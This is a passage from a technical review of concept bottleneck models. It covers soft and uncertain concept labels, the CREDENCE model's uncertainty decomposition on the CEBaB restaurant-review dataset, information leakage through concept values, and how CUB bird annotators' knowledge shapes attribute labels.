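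The model uses held-out images to choose a distance cutoff, then returns every class within it, or no class if there are none. This technique, called conformal prediction, should include the true class for at least 95% of images if the held-out and test images are alike. On CUB, the model returned no class for 53.3% of test images. Zhang and colleagues report that 95.0% of its answers contained the true class, but this can only refer to the images for which it returned at least one class. Across all test images, the figure is about $0.467\times0.950=44\%$, far below the intended 95%. Zhang and colleagues note that the model was much less accurate on CUB's test images than on its training images, which suggests that the held-out and test images weren't alike.

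Distance from a typical bird is also a questionable measure of uncertainty. A Blue Jay with a yellow crown should be far from the Blue Jay list even when its crown is clearly visible. Zhang and colleagues have not yet compared their method with ProbCBM or SCBMs.

The most recent variant deals with machine-generated labels. In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Li and Huai (2026) asked GPT-3, a language model, to list important features for each class. An object detector then searched each training image for the features on its class's list and gave each detection a confidence score. Their method turns detections above a confidence threshold into hard labels, so the training labels do not preserve how confident the detector was.

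Li and Huai choose the confidence cutoff using conformal methods, which guarantee that the selected concepts meet three criteria on average. The concepts should fit the image better than other classes' concepts do, cover the range of features on the class's list, and not repeat each other. The resulting model identified 75.5% of CUB species, compared with 74.4% for the best earlier method they tested. But none of the three criteria directly measures whether a feature is in the photograph. Adding concepts can only improve a set's scores, so when a set falls short, the method lowers the cutoff and accepts less certain detections.

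## Separating the model's ignorance from annotators' disagreement

The models that predict a distribution for each concept don't learn from annotators' disagreement. When such a model's prediction is uncertain, a user can't tell whether the model lacks training data or whether people would disagree about the concept too. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, try to separate these two sources of uncertainty with CREDENCE, a CBM for text. Their example is a restaurant review that calls a waiter "efficient, I suppose". A model might give the concept "good service" a probability of 60% because its training data included little such hedged praise, which more data could fix. Or the phrase may be ambivalent, so readers would disagree about it however much data the model had.

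### CEBaB

The main test of CREDENCE uses the dataset introduced in *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022). The dataset began as 2,299 short reviews from OpenTable, a restaurant booking site. Crowdworkers then rewrote the reviews to change one topic at a time, for instance by describing the food as bad or removing any mention of it, which brought the total to 15,089 texts.

CEBaB is a dataset of restaurant reviews labelled for four topics that a CBM can use as concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Five workers labelled each topic in a review as positive, negative or "can't tell", which the dataset stores as "unknown". Five workers also rated each review from one to five stars. The dataset keeps every vote, so it records disagreement about the same text, whereas CUB-S rarely records disagreement about the same photograph. However, Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB to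 test methods for explaining models, not to study ambiguity.

### One review through CREDENCE

The Hugging Face copy of the dataset includes a review that begins "Too noisy, but ambiance was great" and then complains that conversation was impossible. All five workers rated the ambiance positive. Four rated the noise negative and one rated it positive. For both food and service, four chose "unknown" and one chose negative.

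CREDENCE would handle this review as follows, with invented numbers for the predictions:

1. *Encode the text.* A pretrained language model, such as RoBERTa, turns the review into a list of numbers. This encoder does not change during training.
2. *Predict each concept five times.* Five small networks, called heads, each give a probability that the concept is positive. They differ in size and other settings so that they make different mistakes. For service, suppose they give 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50.
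3. *Form an interval.* The interval runs from the lowest head to the highest, here from 0.30 to 0.50. "Credal" is the technical term for a set of probabilities that stands in for a single one.
4. *Measure epistemic uncertainty.* This is the variance across the heads:
$$U_{\text{epi}}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{h=1}^{5}(p_h-\bar p)^2=0.005.$$
5. *Predict aleatoric uncertainty.* A separate head gives each concept a number between 0 and 1. Its training target is 1 if annotators marked the concept "unknown" and 0 otherwise. By majority vote, the targets for this review are 1 for food and service and 0 for ambiance and noise.
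6. *Predict the class.* A linear layer receives the average of the five heads for each concept, such as 0.40 for service, and classifies the review as negative, neutral or positive.

The intervals can also give a range for the class score. Suppose the score for a positive review is twice the service value plus the noise value, and the interval for noise is 0.1 to 0.3. The score then lies between $2\times0.3+0.1=0.7$ and $2\times0.5+0.3=1.3$. The ordinary prediction uses only the averages, and the aleatoric output from step 5 affects neither the prediction nor the range.

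### The results on CEBaB

Mukherjee and colleagues measured two Spearman correlations, which compare how two quantities rank the same cases (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The first is between epistemic uncertainty and whether the model got the class wrong, and the second is between aleatoric uncertainty and the share of annotators who chose "unknown".

| Model | Class accuracy | Epistemic uncertainty and errors | Aleatoric uncertainty and "unknown" rate |
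|---|---|---|---|
| ProbCBM | 70.6% | 0.156 | 0.341 |
| Five separate CBMs | 71.0% | 0.189 | 0.356 |
| CREDENCE with RoBERTa | 71.6% | 0.287 | 0.785 |
| The same without the aleatoric head | 71.8% | 0.285 | 0.356 |

The correlation of 0.785 is more than twice that of the best baseline, but the comparison is uneven because only CREDENCE trained on the "unknown" labels. The result shows that a model can learn to predict from the text when people will answer "unknown". It also shows that disagreement between a model's own heads is a poor substitute for human votes. The best alternative without votes was to train the output to predict the size of the model's concept errors, and this reached a correlation of 0.523.

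The epistemic signal is better than the baselines' but still modest. It depends on the heads having different configurations, and its correlation with errors fell to 0.087 when all five were identical. All five heads also read the same encoder's output. If the encoder loses the hesitation in "I suppose", the heads may all give the same wrong answer, and the variance will be low.

### Removing the aleatoric head

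The last row of the table matters most for concept use. Removing the aleatoric head cut the correlation with "unknown" votes to 0.356 but barely changed accuracy or the epistemic signal. Mukherjee and colleagues found the same pattern on three other text datasets, where accuracy was 0.2 or 0.3 points higher without the head.

The design makes this almost inevitable. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ale}},$$

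where the last term compares the aleatoric output with the "unknown" labels. This term depends only on the aleatoric head, because the encoder is fixed. Its gradient with respect to the concept heads and the classifier is therefore zero. CREDENCE reports annotators' doubt much better than the baselines, but its predicted concepts, and the way it uses them to choose a class, are essentially those of a model that never saw the doubt.

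Doubling the weight on the last term didn't improve concept accuracy either. In Mukherjee and colleagues' test, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 72.4%, while the correlation with "unknown" votes rose to 0.812. This small loss could be due to chance or to shared training settings, such as a cap on the total size of each update.

They also report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.078 without the aleatoric head and 0.041 with it, but they don't say which probabilities they scored. They probably didn't score the class or concept probabilities, since those don't depend on this head. Across the six versions they tried, the ECE was lower whenever the correlation with "unknown" votes was higher, which suggests that they computed the ECE from the aleatoric output itself.

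That explanation also has a problem. Without the aleatoric head, Mukherjee and colleagues use disagreement between the concept heads instead, and the variances they list are all below 0.06. About half of their labels are "unknown", so treating these variances as probabilities of "unknown" would give an ECE close to 0.5, unless they rescaled the variances first. The reported fall is therefore not evidence that the concept probabilities became better calibrated.

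### Unknown or just not mentioned

Mukherjee and colleagues interpret "unknown" as a sign that the text is ambiguous and that people can't agree about it. But Abraham and colleagues define it to mean that the review expresses no opinion on the topic. If a review never mentions the service, for example, five people can easily agree on "unknown".

The votes on individual reviews show how far the two can diverge. The last column below gives the share of pairs of workers who chose different answers:

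| Review | Topic | Votes | "Unknown" rate | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Too noisy, but ambiance was great..." | Service | 4 unknown, 1 negative | 80% | 40% |
| The same review | Noise | 4 negative, 1 positive | 0% | 40% |
| "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" | Ambiance | 3 negative, 2 unknown | 40% | 60% |
| "The food was average, but the service was terrible." | Food | 3 negative, 1 unknown, 1 positive | 20% | 70% |

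The votes on service and noise in the first review are equally divided, but the aleatoric head learns to classify service as ambiguous and noise as clear. Annotators disagreed most about the food in the last review, and its "unknown" rate is low.

Across the whole dataset, workers rarely failed to reach a majority. Of about 46,650 topics they labelled, only 667 had no answer with at least three of the five votes. Abraham and colleagues also report that 99% of the edits received the majority label the editor intended, and many of those edits were meant to hide a topic. Workers therefore mostly agree on when a topic is missing.

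Some topics have no votes at all. An example record on Abraham and colleagues' website, a complaint about an overbooked restaurant, has votes for service and noise but blanks for food and ambiance. Mukherjee and colleagues say that 52.2% of CEBaB's labels are "unknown", which is much higher than the 37% one gets from the published counts of majority labels. Counting the blanks as "unknown" almost exactly reproduces their figures:

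| Topic | "Unknown" among labelled topics | "Unknown" including blanks | Share that Mukherjee and colleagues report | Correlation with aleatoric output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 19% | 24% | 25% | 0.72 |
| Service | 32% | 45% | 45% | 0.78 |
| Ambiance | 47% | 62% | 63% | 0.81 |
| Noise | 62% | 76% | 76% | 0.83 |

Nearly a quarter of the topics counted in Mukherjee and colleagues' figures seem to have had no annotators who could disagree. The researchers take the rising correlations in the last column as a sign that the output works better for more ambiguous concepts. A simpler explanation is that reviewers often write about food and seldom about noise, and that a language model can easily detect whether a review mentions noise.

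Two other findings fit this explanation. The reviews with high aleatoric uncertainty average 4.2 words, compared with 12.1 for the rest, and shorter reviews can cover fewer topics. The correlations are also much lower on datasets without CEBaB's "unknown" option, at 0.445 for HateXplain (toxic posts) and 0.198 for GoEmotions (28 emotions). These tasks differ from CEBaB in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

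Two results fit less well. The review "Best restaurant in the city!" mentions none of the four topics, but its average aleatoric uncertainty was only 0.08. And when Mukherjee and colleagues trained the output on the entropy of the votes, which is zero for a unanimous "unknown", the correlation was still 0.756. They don't say whether they changed the test target too. If they didn't, "unknown" votes and disagreement must often occur together in CEBaB, perhaps because one worker in five tends to read an opinion into a review that doesn't state one.

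Three members of the team adopted this target in a companion paper with Marius Kloft, *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026). They train the aleatoric output on vote entropy, so five votes for "unknown" count as no ambiguity. They also warn that keeping the two outputs' parameters separate doesn't guarantee that either output measures the kind of uncertainty it is named for.

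### Correcting the most uncertain concepts

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the two kinds of uncertainty also help people choose which concepts to correct. They replaced the model's predictions for the most uncertain concepts with the true labels and measured the gain in class accuracy. On CEBaB, accuracy rose by 18.7 points when they chose concepts by aleatoric uncertainty and by 6.4 points when they chose by epistemic uncertainty. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the gains were 19.1 and 2.1 points.

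The CEBaB figures come from a single run, and the description of the procedure can't be quite right. They report correcting the top five concepts, but CEBaB has only four, and correcting all four in every review would give the same accuracy in any order. They also report comparing both strategies with random selection but don't give the results, so we don't know whether aleatoric uncertainty is a good guide or epistemic uncertainty is an unusually bad one.

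The SST-2 result is also hard to attribute to human disagreement. That dataset has no disagreement labels, and a language model supplied its concept annotations. For such data, CREDENCE can instead train the aleatoric head to predict the size of concept errors. A head trained this way would pick out the concepts most likely to be wrong, and correcting those should help a lot whether or not people disagree about them.

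Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the advantage to annotators disagreeing most about the concepts that matter most for the class. CEBaB's data suggest the opposite, since noise has the highest share of "unknown" labels and the smallest effect on the rating. Abraham and colleagues found that changing noise from negative to positive raised a review's rating by only 0.72 stars on average, compared with 1.84 for food.

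Another possibility is that the corrections give the classifier information about which topics a review leaves out. This would resemble the CheXpert experiments, where entering "uncertain" as a separate value partly revealed the class. Whether this happens depends on which number stands for "unknown" in a correction, which Mukherjee and colleagues don't specify. Whatever the explanation, the aleatoric output is used only to choose which concepts to correct, and the gain comes from the true labels and the classifier's response to them.

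### Sending cases to people

The most practical argument for separating the two uncertainties is that they call for different responses. Mukherjee and colleagues split CEBaB's reviews at the median of each score:

| Epistemic | Aleatoric | Proposed response | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Automate | 78.8% |
| High | Low | Collect more training data | 56.6% |
| Low | High | Send to a person | 85.7% |
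| High | High | Decline to answer | 65.3% |

The reviews marked for human review are the ones the model classifies best. One hundred of them would contain about 14 errors, compared with about 43 in 100 reviews marked for data collection. To catch mistakes, people should check reviews with high epistemic uncertainty.

Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge this but still defend the rule. They argue that even if the model matches the majority label on a review such as "Disappointing.", some readers could reasonably disagree with that label, so a person should decide. This is a good argument where a decision affects people who might dispute it. In content moderation, for example, a confident prediction from a model trained on majority votes could hide that a third of readers see a post differently.

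It is less convincing for CEBaB, because "unknown" often means the information is missing from the review. A person who reads "Disappointing." also can't tell whether the service was bad. It would be better to leave that concept blank or ask the diner. Routing would benefit from an output that distinguishes disagreement among annotators from missing information, and CEBaB's individual votes are detailed enough to train one.

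Collecting more data may also fail to address the cause of some errors. CREDENCE misclassified a review that praised the lobster macaroni and called the service terrible. Mukherjee and colleagues say that the heads disagreed about how to combine the two opinions, but the heads only predict concepts. A single linear layer combines those predictions, and the error may have come from its weights even if the predictions were correct.

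### Telling a model how sure the source is

CREDENCE's classifier never receives the aleatoric output. Chatterjee and colleagues did give such information to the model making the decision, in a larger study that includes the CUB experiment with certainty marks. In every comparison, they kept the attributes and their order the same and varied only whether they included the source's certainty. The design therefore tests how a model uses concept values, not whether those values match the image.

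They used three image datasets. The gains below are for the three text-only models, in percentage points of macro-F1:

| Dataset | Task | Source of the uncertainty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Choose among 7 to 9 bird species | Crowdworkers' "guessing", "probably" or "definitely" | 2.0 to 7.8 |
| SUN | Choose among 4 types of scene | Match scores from BLIP, an image-and-text model | 5.9 to 26.2 |
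| Derm7pt | Decide whether a skin lesion is malignant | Confidence of seven image classifiers | 0.3 to 9.1 |

Only CUB's uncertainty comes from people. SUN also includes three annotators' votes on each attribute, but Chatterjee and colleagues used these only to describe what is typical of each type of scene.

The large gains on SUN probably have little to do with subtle doubt. For each image, the prompt listed the ten attributes with the highest BLIP scores out of 20, however low those scores were. Chatterjee and colleagues looked at images where adding the seven lower-ranked attributes caused an error only when the scores were missing. Those seven attributes had average scores of about 0.04 to 0.05 out of 1. Without the scores, the prompt listed attributes as present even though BLIP's scores indicated they were almost certainly absent.

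They also tested whether each score had to be paired with the right attribute. On SUN, with the attributes in random order, Qwen3-32B's macro-F1 was 0.39 without scores, 0.66 with the correct scores and 0.46 with the same scores shuffled among the attributes. The other two models also did best with the correct scores. This is good evidence that the models used each score to judge its own attribute, although two of the three models did better with shuffled scores than with none.

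Chatterjee and colleagues didn't run this test on CUB, so we don't know whether the models used "guessing" to discount the attribute it described. They did test whether a simple classifier could use the certainty marks to predict whether a model's final answer was correct. It scored 0.56 and 0.47 for the two models, where 0.5 is chance, compared with about 0.8 for BLIP's scores on SUN. The classifier received only summaries, such as the share of attributes marked "guessing", which don't show whether the doubtful attributes mattered for identifying the species.

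## The case that soft labels improve only calibration

Sceptics have two reasons to doubt that soft labels make a model use concepts more faithfully. A model's concept predictions can be perfectly calibrated without using the feature that the concept names, and a concept value anywhere between 0 and 1 can carry hidden information about the class.

### Calibrated without looking

Suppose a network recognises the species, $s(x)$, and then outputs the share of that species' photographs that have the concept label $c=1$:

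$$p(x)=P(c=1\mid s(x)).$$

Its calibration error is zero. The photographs for which it outputs 0.7 may come from several species, but 70% of the photographs in each of those species have the label, so 70% of the whole group do too. The same is true of every other output.

The proof also holds if $s(x)$ is the colour of the background rather than the species, as long as the network outputs the right share for each colour.

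Suppose species A and B are equally common, and the label "yellow crown" applies to 90% of the photographs of A and 10% of those of B, so the network outputs 0.9 for every A and 0.1 for every B. Its calibration error is zero, and if we round its outputs to yes or no, they match the label in 90% of the photographs of each species, so its concept accuracy is 90%. But if someone paints a species A bird's crown blue, the network still outputs 0.9 because the rest of the bird still looks like A. Ordinary test photographs contain no painted crowns, so neither score reflects this error.

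Cross-entropy is lower for a network that uses the crown, provided each label describes its own photograph. The network that recognises the species has an average loss of 0.33, while one that outputs 0.99 for yellow crowns and 0.01 for all others has a loss of 0.01.

If we replace the labels with species averages, every photograph of A has the label 0.9 and every photograph of B has 0.1. The first network's loss is still 0.33, which is now the lowest possible. The loss of the network that looks at the crown rises to 0.84, because its predictions follow the individual bird rather than the species average. Training on species averages therefore discourages grounding, as training on majority votes does.

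*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Margeloiu and colleagues that used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. The maps suggested that concepts often had no basis in meaningful features of the image, whether training was independent, sequential or joint.

### Four classes in one concept

The second part of the argument concerns leakage. Suppose a model has to distinguish four species using only the concept "black wings":

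| Species | Wings | Predicted value | Rounded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not black | 0.2 | No |
| 2 | Not black | 0.4 | No |
| 3 | Black | 0.6 | Yes |
| 4 | Black | 0.8 | Yes |

Every rounded answer is correct, so the model appears to users to get the wings right. But these values carry two bits of information about the species, enough to identify all four, while a yes or no carries only one bit and can only separate them into two pairs.

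Even a linear label predictor can recover the species from this code. If $p$ is the concept value, the predictor can give the species with value $v$ the score $2vp-v^2$. This equals $p^2-(p-v)^2$, so the species whose value is closest to $p$ scores highest. At $p=0.6$ the four scores are 0.20, 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32, and the model correctly picks species 3.

Now a person confirms that the wings are black and sets the value to 1. The scores become 0.36, 0.64, 0.84 and 0.96, so the model switches to species 4. The correction was accurate, but it erased the code and made the prediction wrong.

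The differences can be much smaller than this. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of cats and dogs, which both have fur and tails. A concept predictor could give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats, and do the reverse for dogs. The label predictor could then tell them apart by comparing the two probabilities. Joint training encourages this, because a tiny increase in the concept loss can greatly reduce the classification loss.

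### The original experiments

The classic experiments on leakage used hard training labels. Only the predictions were soft, because the concept predictor passed probabilities or scores to the label predictor instead of zeros and ones. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) calls such predictions "soft concept labels", which can be confusing. The experiments show what a label predictor can extract from soft values, but not whether training on soft human labels increases or reduces leakage.

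Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage doesn't require joint training. They trained a network on handwritten digits to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct label for both concepts was always "no". They then trained a second network to predict from the two concept probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. It reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

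The first network had never learned about odd and even numbers, but its probabilities varied with the shape of the digit, and shape helps distinguish odd digits from even ones.

In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used concepts with no meaning at all. They divided images of 0, 1, 6 and 7 at random boundaries in pixel space and treated the side on which each image fell as a concept. They again predicted whether the digit was even:

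| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes or no | Accuracy from soft predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The hard values also do better than chance, but that isn't necessarily leakage, since a random boundary can happen to separate some odd digits from even ones. The gap between the columns is better evidence of leakage, and it grows from 3 to 14 percentage points as the number of concepts increases.

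Leakage can raise accuracy more when relevant concepts are missing. Mahinpei and colleagues also built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, in which the class was whether at least two were true. The first two concepts alone allow at most 75% accuracy, because the third decides the class whenever they differ. A jointly trained CBM with only those two concepts exceeded 90%.

Havasi and colleagues tested leakage on CUB with majority-vote labels. In this table, $\lambda$ is the weight on the concept loss in joint training:

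| Model | All 112 concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, $\lambda=0.1$ | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With $\lambda=0.01$, the model identified most of the birds but got the full list of concepts right only 0.1% of the time. That figure may make its concept predictions look worse than they are, because one mistake among the 112 concepts counts as a failure. If mistakes were independent, a model that was right about 94% of individual concepts would also get about 0.1% of the lists right.

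The interventions are stronger evidence. When Havasi and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the labels, the species accuracy of the sequential and joint soft models fell quickly. These models still made mistakes when every concept was correct. Hard models and independently trained soft models improved.

One remedy is to round the concept values before passing them on. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, rounding brought accuracy back to about 50% on tasks where the concepts contained no information about the class. But it also discards the difference between 0.6 and 0.95, which soft labels are supposed to preserve. Stochastic CBMs instead draw zeros and ones at random according to the probabilities. Averaging over many draws retains some of that information, but some of the leak may then return.

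### Species averages as fingerprints

Species-averaged soft labels are especially risky because they put class information into the training target itself. Suppose three species all have black wings. A majority vote gives all three the label 1. Averaging might give them 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, if workers marked black wings in 45, 48 and 51 of 60 photographs. The concept value can then be used to tell the three species apart.

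These fractions may have little to do with the wings themselves. One species might perch with its wings out of view more often, or its photographs might have more glare. Every photograph of a species gets the same fraction, so the fraction can help identify the species. With 60 photographs per species, the share of yes votes can take 61 values, so two concepts allow $61^2=3{,}721$ combinations, far more than the 200 species in CUB.

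A full list of majority-vote labels also identifies the species. A single majority-vote label can only divide the species into two groups, but a single averaged label can sometimes identify one species.

How much of this code a network would learn depends on the training method. If it outputs 0.825 for two equally common species with averages of 0.80 and 0.85, the concept loss is only about 0.002 above its minimum, so that loss barely penalises the network for ignoring the difference. Joint training penalises this much more, because the difference helps to identify the species. The sceptics' worry is therefore most plausible for joint training on species averages, and weaker when the concept predictor is trained separately.

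Collins and colleagues got their best results on CUB when they used species averages for both training and corrections. Part of the gain could come from the averages identifying the species, but the team didn't measure leakage.

### Why standard tests can miss the fingerprints

More recent work has tried to measure leakage directly. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define it as the information that the predicted concepts $\hat c$ provide about the class $y$ beyond what the concept labels $c$ provide:

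$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid\hat c,c).$$

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses the same quantity. To estimate it, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the labels alone and another on the labels and predictions together, then compare their log losses. On synthetic data with known amounts of leakage, the estimate mostly rose and fell with the leakage, but it was sometimes negative, which the true value can't be.

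This measure doesn't work on CUB with class-level labels. The full list of labels identifies the species, so $H(y\mid c)=0$ and the measured leakage is zero whatever the model does. Species-averaged soft labels have the same problem, because the measure counts the pattern of values that identifies a species as part of the concept.

Testing fewer concepts at a time makes leakage easier to detect. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains classifiers on the first concept, then the first two, and so on, and compares how well true and predicted values identify the class. This could reveal leakage on CUB with hard labels, because the first few labels don't identify the species. However, the true values must be hard labels, because with species averages both the true and predicted values would identify the species.

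Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, train several CBMs separately and combine the concept predictor of one with the label predictor of another. If each model encodes concepts in its own way, the swapped halves shouldn't work together. On a synthetic task with coloured shapes, models trained with little weight on the concept loss had almost perfect accuracy before the swap and fell to chance after it. On CUB, with full weight on the concept loss, swapping reduced the accuracy of ordinary joint models by only 0.49 percentage points.

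The CUB result suggests that the models don't use private codes, but it doesn't show that their concepts are grounded. Two networks that both recognise the species and output its list of concepts would also be interchangeable, so models could pass the swap test while all relying on fingerprints. Species averages would make a shared code easy to learn, because every model would train on the same fractions.

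Galliamov and colleagues try to prevent leakage by penalising the total information that passes from the image to the concepts. On CUB, one version of their penalty raised ProbCBM's species accuracy from 71.8% to 74.1% and its concept accuracy from 95.6% to 96.0%. They also report less leakage across the models they tested. However, naming one of 200 species takes at most $\log_2 200\approx7.6$ bits, while describing each bird's visible features can take many more. A penalty on total information could therefore favour a model that recognises the species and outputs the concepts associated with it.

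### The defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage isn't always bad, because real concept sets are usually incomplete and a model restricted to them can't be accurate. It calls leakage "benign" if it supplies the missing information without interfering with the concepts. This requires that the information about each concept stay in an identifiable part of the representation, where a person can correct it.

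Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on CUB with only 22 concepts. An independently trained CBM identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model with 500 extra values with no assigned meaning identified 73.3%, and its concept predictions were about as good. The hybrid's training also penalized wrong class predictions made with every concept set to its true value. Interventions on the hybrid worked well with this added loss but barely helped without it.

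The two models also relied on similar concepts. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five most influential inputs for each species, compared with 4.5 for two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points.

This is a good argument against treating all leakage as harmful, but it doesn't justify species-averaged labels. The hybrid keeps the extra information in separate values, so the "black wings" value can still represent only whether the wings are black. An average of 0.80 puts the species information into the concept value, so correcting that value erases the information. The experiment also doesn't test grounding, since a model could score well on it by inferring the concepts from the species.

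### The reply from image-level labels

Defenders of soft labels can reply that the sceptics' argument mostly applies to averages. When one person looks at a photograph and says they are 70% sure the crown is yellow, that number has a defined meaning. It can also differ between photographs of the same species, so a model can't predict it from the species alone.

Suppose the crown is clearly visible in half of a species' photographs, where people answer 0.95, and hidden in the other half, where they answer 0.5. A network that only recognises the species does best by outputting the average, 0.725. Its loss is then 0.14 above the minimum, about 65 times the extra loss from ignoring the difference between averages of 0.80 and 0.85. To avoid this extra loss, the network has to detect whether the crown is visible. Image-level labels could therefore make it harder for the network to use concept values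 as a code for the species.

However, soft labels still leave room for leakage, and in one respect they add to it. Lowering a prediction from 1 to 0.98 adds 0.020 to the concept loss when the label is 1, but moving it from 0.5 to 0.52 when the label is 0.5 adds only 0.0008, or 25 times less. In a jointly trained model that passes on probabilities, a small signal hidden in an uncertain concept therefore adds less to the concept loss than the same signal hidden in a certain one.

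No published experiment seems to have tested which effect is larger. A direct test would be to train the same model separately on majority votes, species averages and image-level soft labels, and compare how much each concept value reveals about the species. CUB's certainty marks would be enough for a rough version.

The test would need a careful baseline, because a model can carry more class information than its labels without any leakage. Suppose half of all birds have black wings, birds of the same species always have the same wing colour, and workers are right 80% of the time. A worker's answer then gives 0.28 bits of information about the species, while a model that always identifies wing colour correctly gives 1 bit. Comparing the model with a single worker would count the extra 0.72 bits as leakage, although the model is only better at recognising black wings. Collecting several labels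 per photograph would reduce this problem.

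## Do annotators' concept labels already contain class knowledge?

Image-level soft labels can discourage a model from inferring concepts from the species, but only if the annotators didn't infer them that way too. Someone who is 95% sure that a bird's belly is white may be describing the photograph, as defenders of soft labels mostly assume, or remembering what the species looks like, as sceptics suspect. Which is true depends on who the annotators were and what they saw, and differs a lot between datasets.

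### An annotator with beliefs about the class

Suppose an annotator sees some evidence $v$ about the belly and has some beliefs $b$ about the species. If a white belly looks the same on every species, Bayes' rule makes the annotator's log-odds a sum of two terms:

$$\log\frac{P(c=1\mid v,b)}{P(c=0\mid v,b)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{P(v\mid c=1)}{P(v\mid c=0)}}_{\text{visual evidence}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{P(c=1\mid b)}{P(c=0\mid b)}}_{\text{class belief}}.$$

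If a branch hides the belly, the visual evidence is zero. A novice who knows nothing about the species also has a class belief of zero, and answers 50%. An expert recognises the species from its head and knows that 95% of its members have white bellies. The expert's class belief is $\log(0.95/0.05)=2.94$, so the expert answers 95%.

The two answers average 72.5%, but this number depends mostly on whom the researchers asked. With three experts and one novice, the same photograph would get a label of 84%. Neither number describes the image, where the belly isn't visible, or the species, where 95% of bellies are white.

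Class beliefs matter less when the evidence is strong. The table shows the probability of a white belly that each annotator would give:

| Annotator | Hidden belly (evidence 0) | Faintly white (evidence 1) | Clearly white (evidence 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50% | 73% | 99% |
| Expert, species usually has a white belly | 95% | 98% | over 99% |
| Expert, species rarely has a white belly | 5% | 13% | 89% |

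All three annotators would call the clearly white belly white, but the two experts would give nearly opposite answers about the faintly white one, based on the same visual evidence. So class knowledge influences labels most in the uncertain cases that soft labels are meant to capture.

If the label is supposed to describe the bird, the expert's 95% is the better answer. But a model trained on such answers learns to predict the belly by recognising the species, as the expert did, so the novice's 50% is the better training label for a grounded concept predictor.

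### What CUB's workers knew

CUB's workers were probably much closer to the novice. In *The Ignorant Led by the Blind*, Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014), who include several of CUB's creators, take it as obvious that non-experts can rarely name the species, noting that the average person has never heard of a Pied-billed Grebe. They hadn't tested this formally, but in a small experiment expert birders identified about 93% of CUB's photographs, so experts labelling the attributes would have known the species nearly every time.

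Whether the workers saw the species' names also matters, because names like "Black-footed Albatross" and "Blue-headed Vireo" reveal a feature even to someone who knows nothing about birds. Wah and colleagues show a picture of the labelling interface, but they don't say in their description whether it displayed the name.

Workers seem to have relied mainly on the photographs. Branson and colleagues show how five workers answered questions about the same birds. For an Ivory Gull, the answers about crown and eye colour were unambiguous, but those about leg colour were highly uncertain. For a poor photograph of a Whip-poor-will, the workers marked many answers "guessing". People who had recognised the species and remembered its features would have had less reason to hesitate.

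But a worker can have useful beliefs without knowing the species. Branson and colleagues note that people can broadly categorise things they don't recognise, and someone who sees a gull's head may reasonably assume the rest of the bird is pale. In one photograph from Saralajew and colleagues, only the bird's head is visible, yet the worker marked features of the body and tail as present. The worker may have guessed from the head, relied on what birds generally look like, or answered carelessly.

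The researchers who processed the labels added much more class knowledge. Branson and colleagues built a system that identifies a bird by asking its user questions, so they needed to know how people tend to answer for each species. They modelled the answers as depending on the species and not on the particular photograph. They argue that this is reasonable if the species determines the attributes and people can see past differences in pose and lighting. For each species, they calculated the share of workers who said yes and adjusted it slightly towards the share for all birds.

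These averages suit that purpose, but they discard the visual evidence in each photograph. The majority vote that Koh and colleagues later introduced also discards this evidence, then rounds the result. For CUB, the sceptics' premise therefore holds only weakly for the original image-level labels but completely for the class-level labels that most models train on.

### The October 2026 audit

In their October 2026 audit, Saralajew and colleagues compared CUB's two kinds of label in more detail. They first trained classifiers to identify the species from the workers' 112 image-level labels, without the photograph. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. With the class-level labels, a lookup table would be right every time.

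If the workers had recognised each species and filled in its usual features, their labels would have identified it far more reliably. Labelling errors could hide some class knowledge, but 37.5% is probably too low for workers who mostly answered from memory.

The image-level and class-level labels differ for about 18% of the image–concept pairs. In 64% to 65% of these conflicts, the worker marked the concept as present, but it is labeled absent at the class level. Hidden body parts would usually produce the opposite conflict, so they can't explain most of the mismatch, although Saralajew and colleagues found lower agreement for concepts that are often out of view. The rest must come from birds that differ from most of their species, workers' mistakes, or features that workers notice only some of the time.

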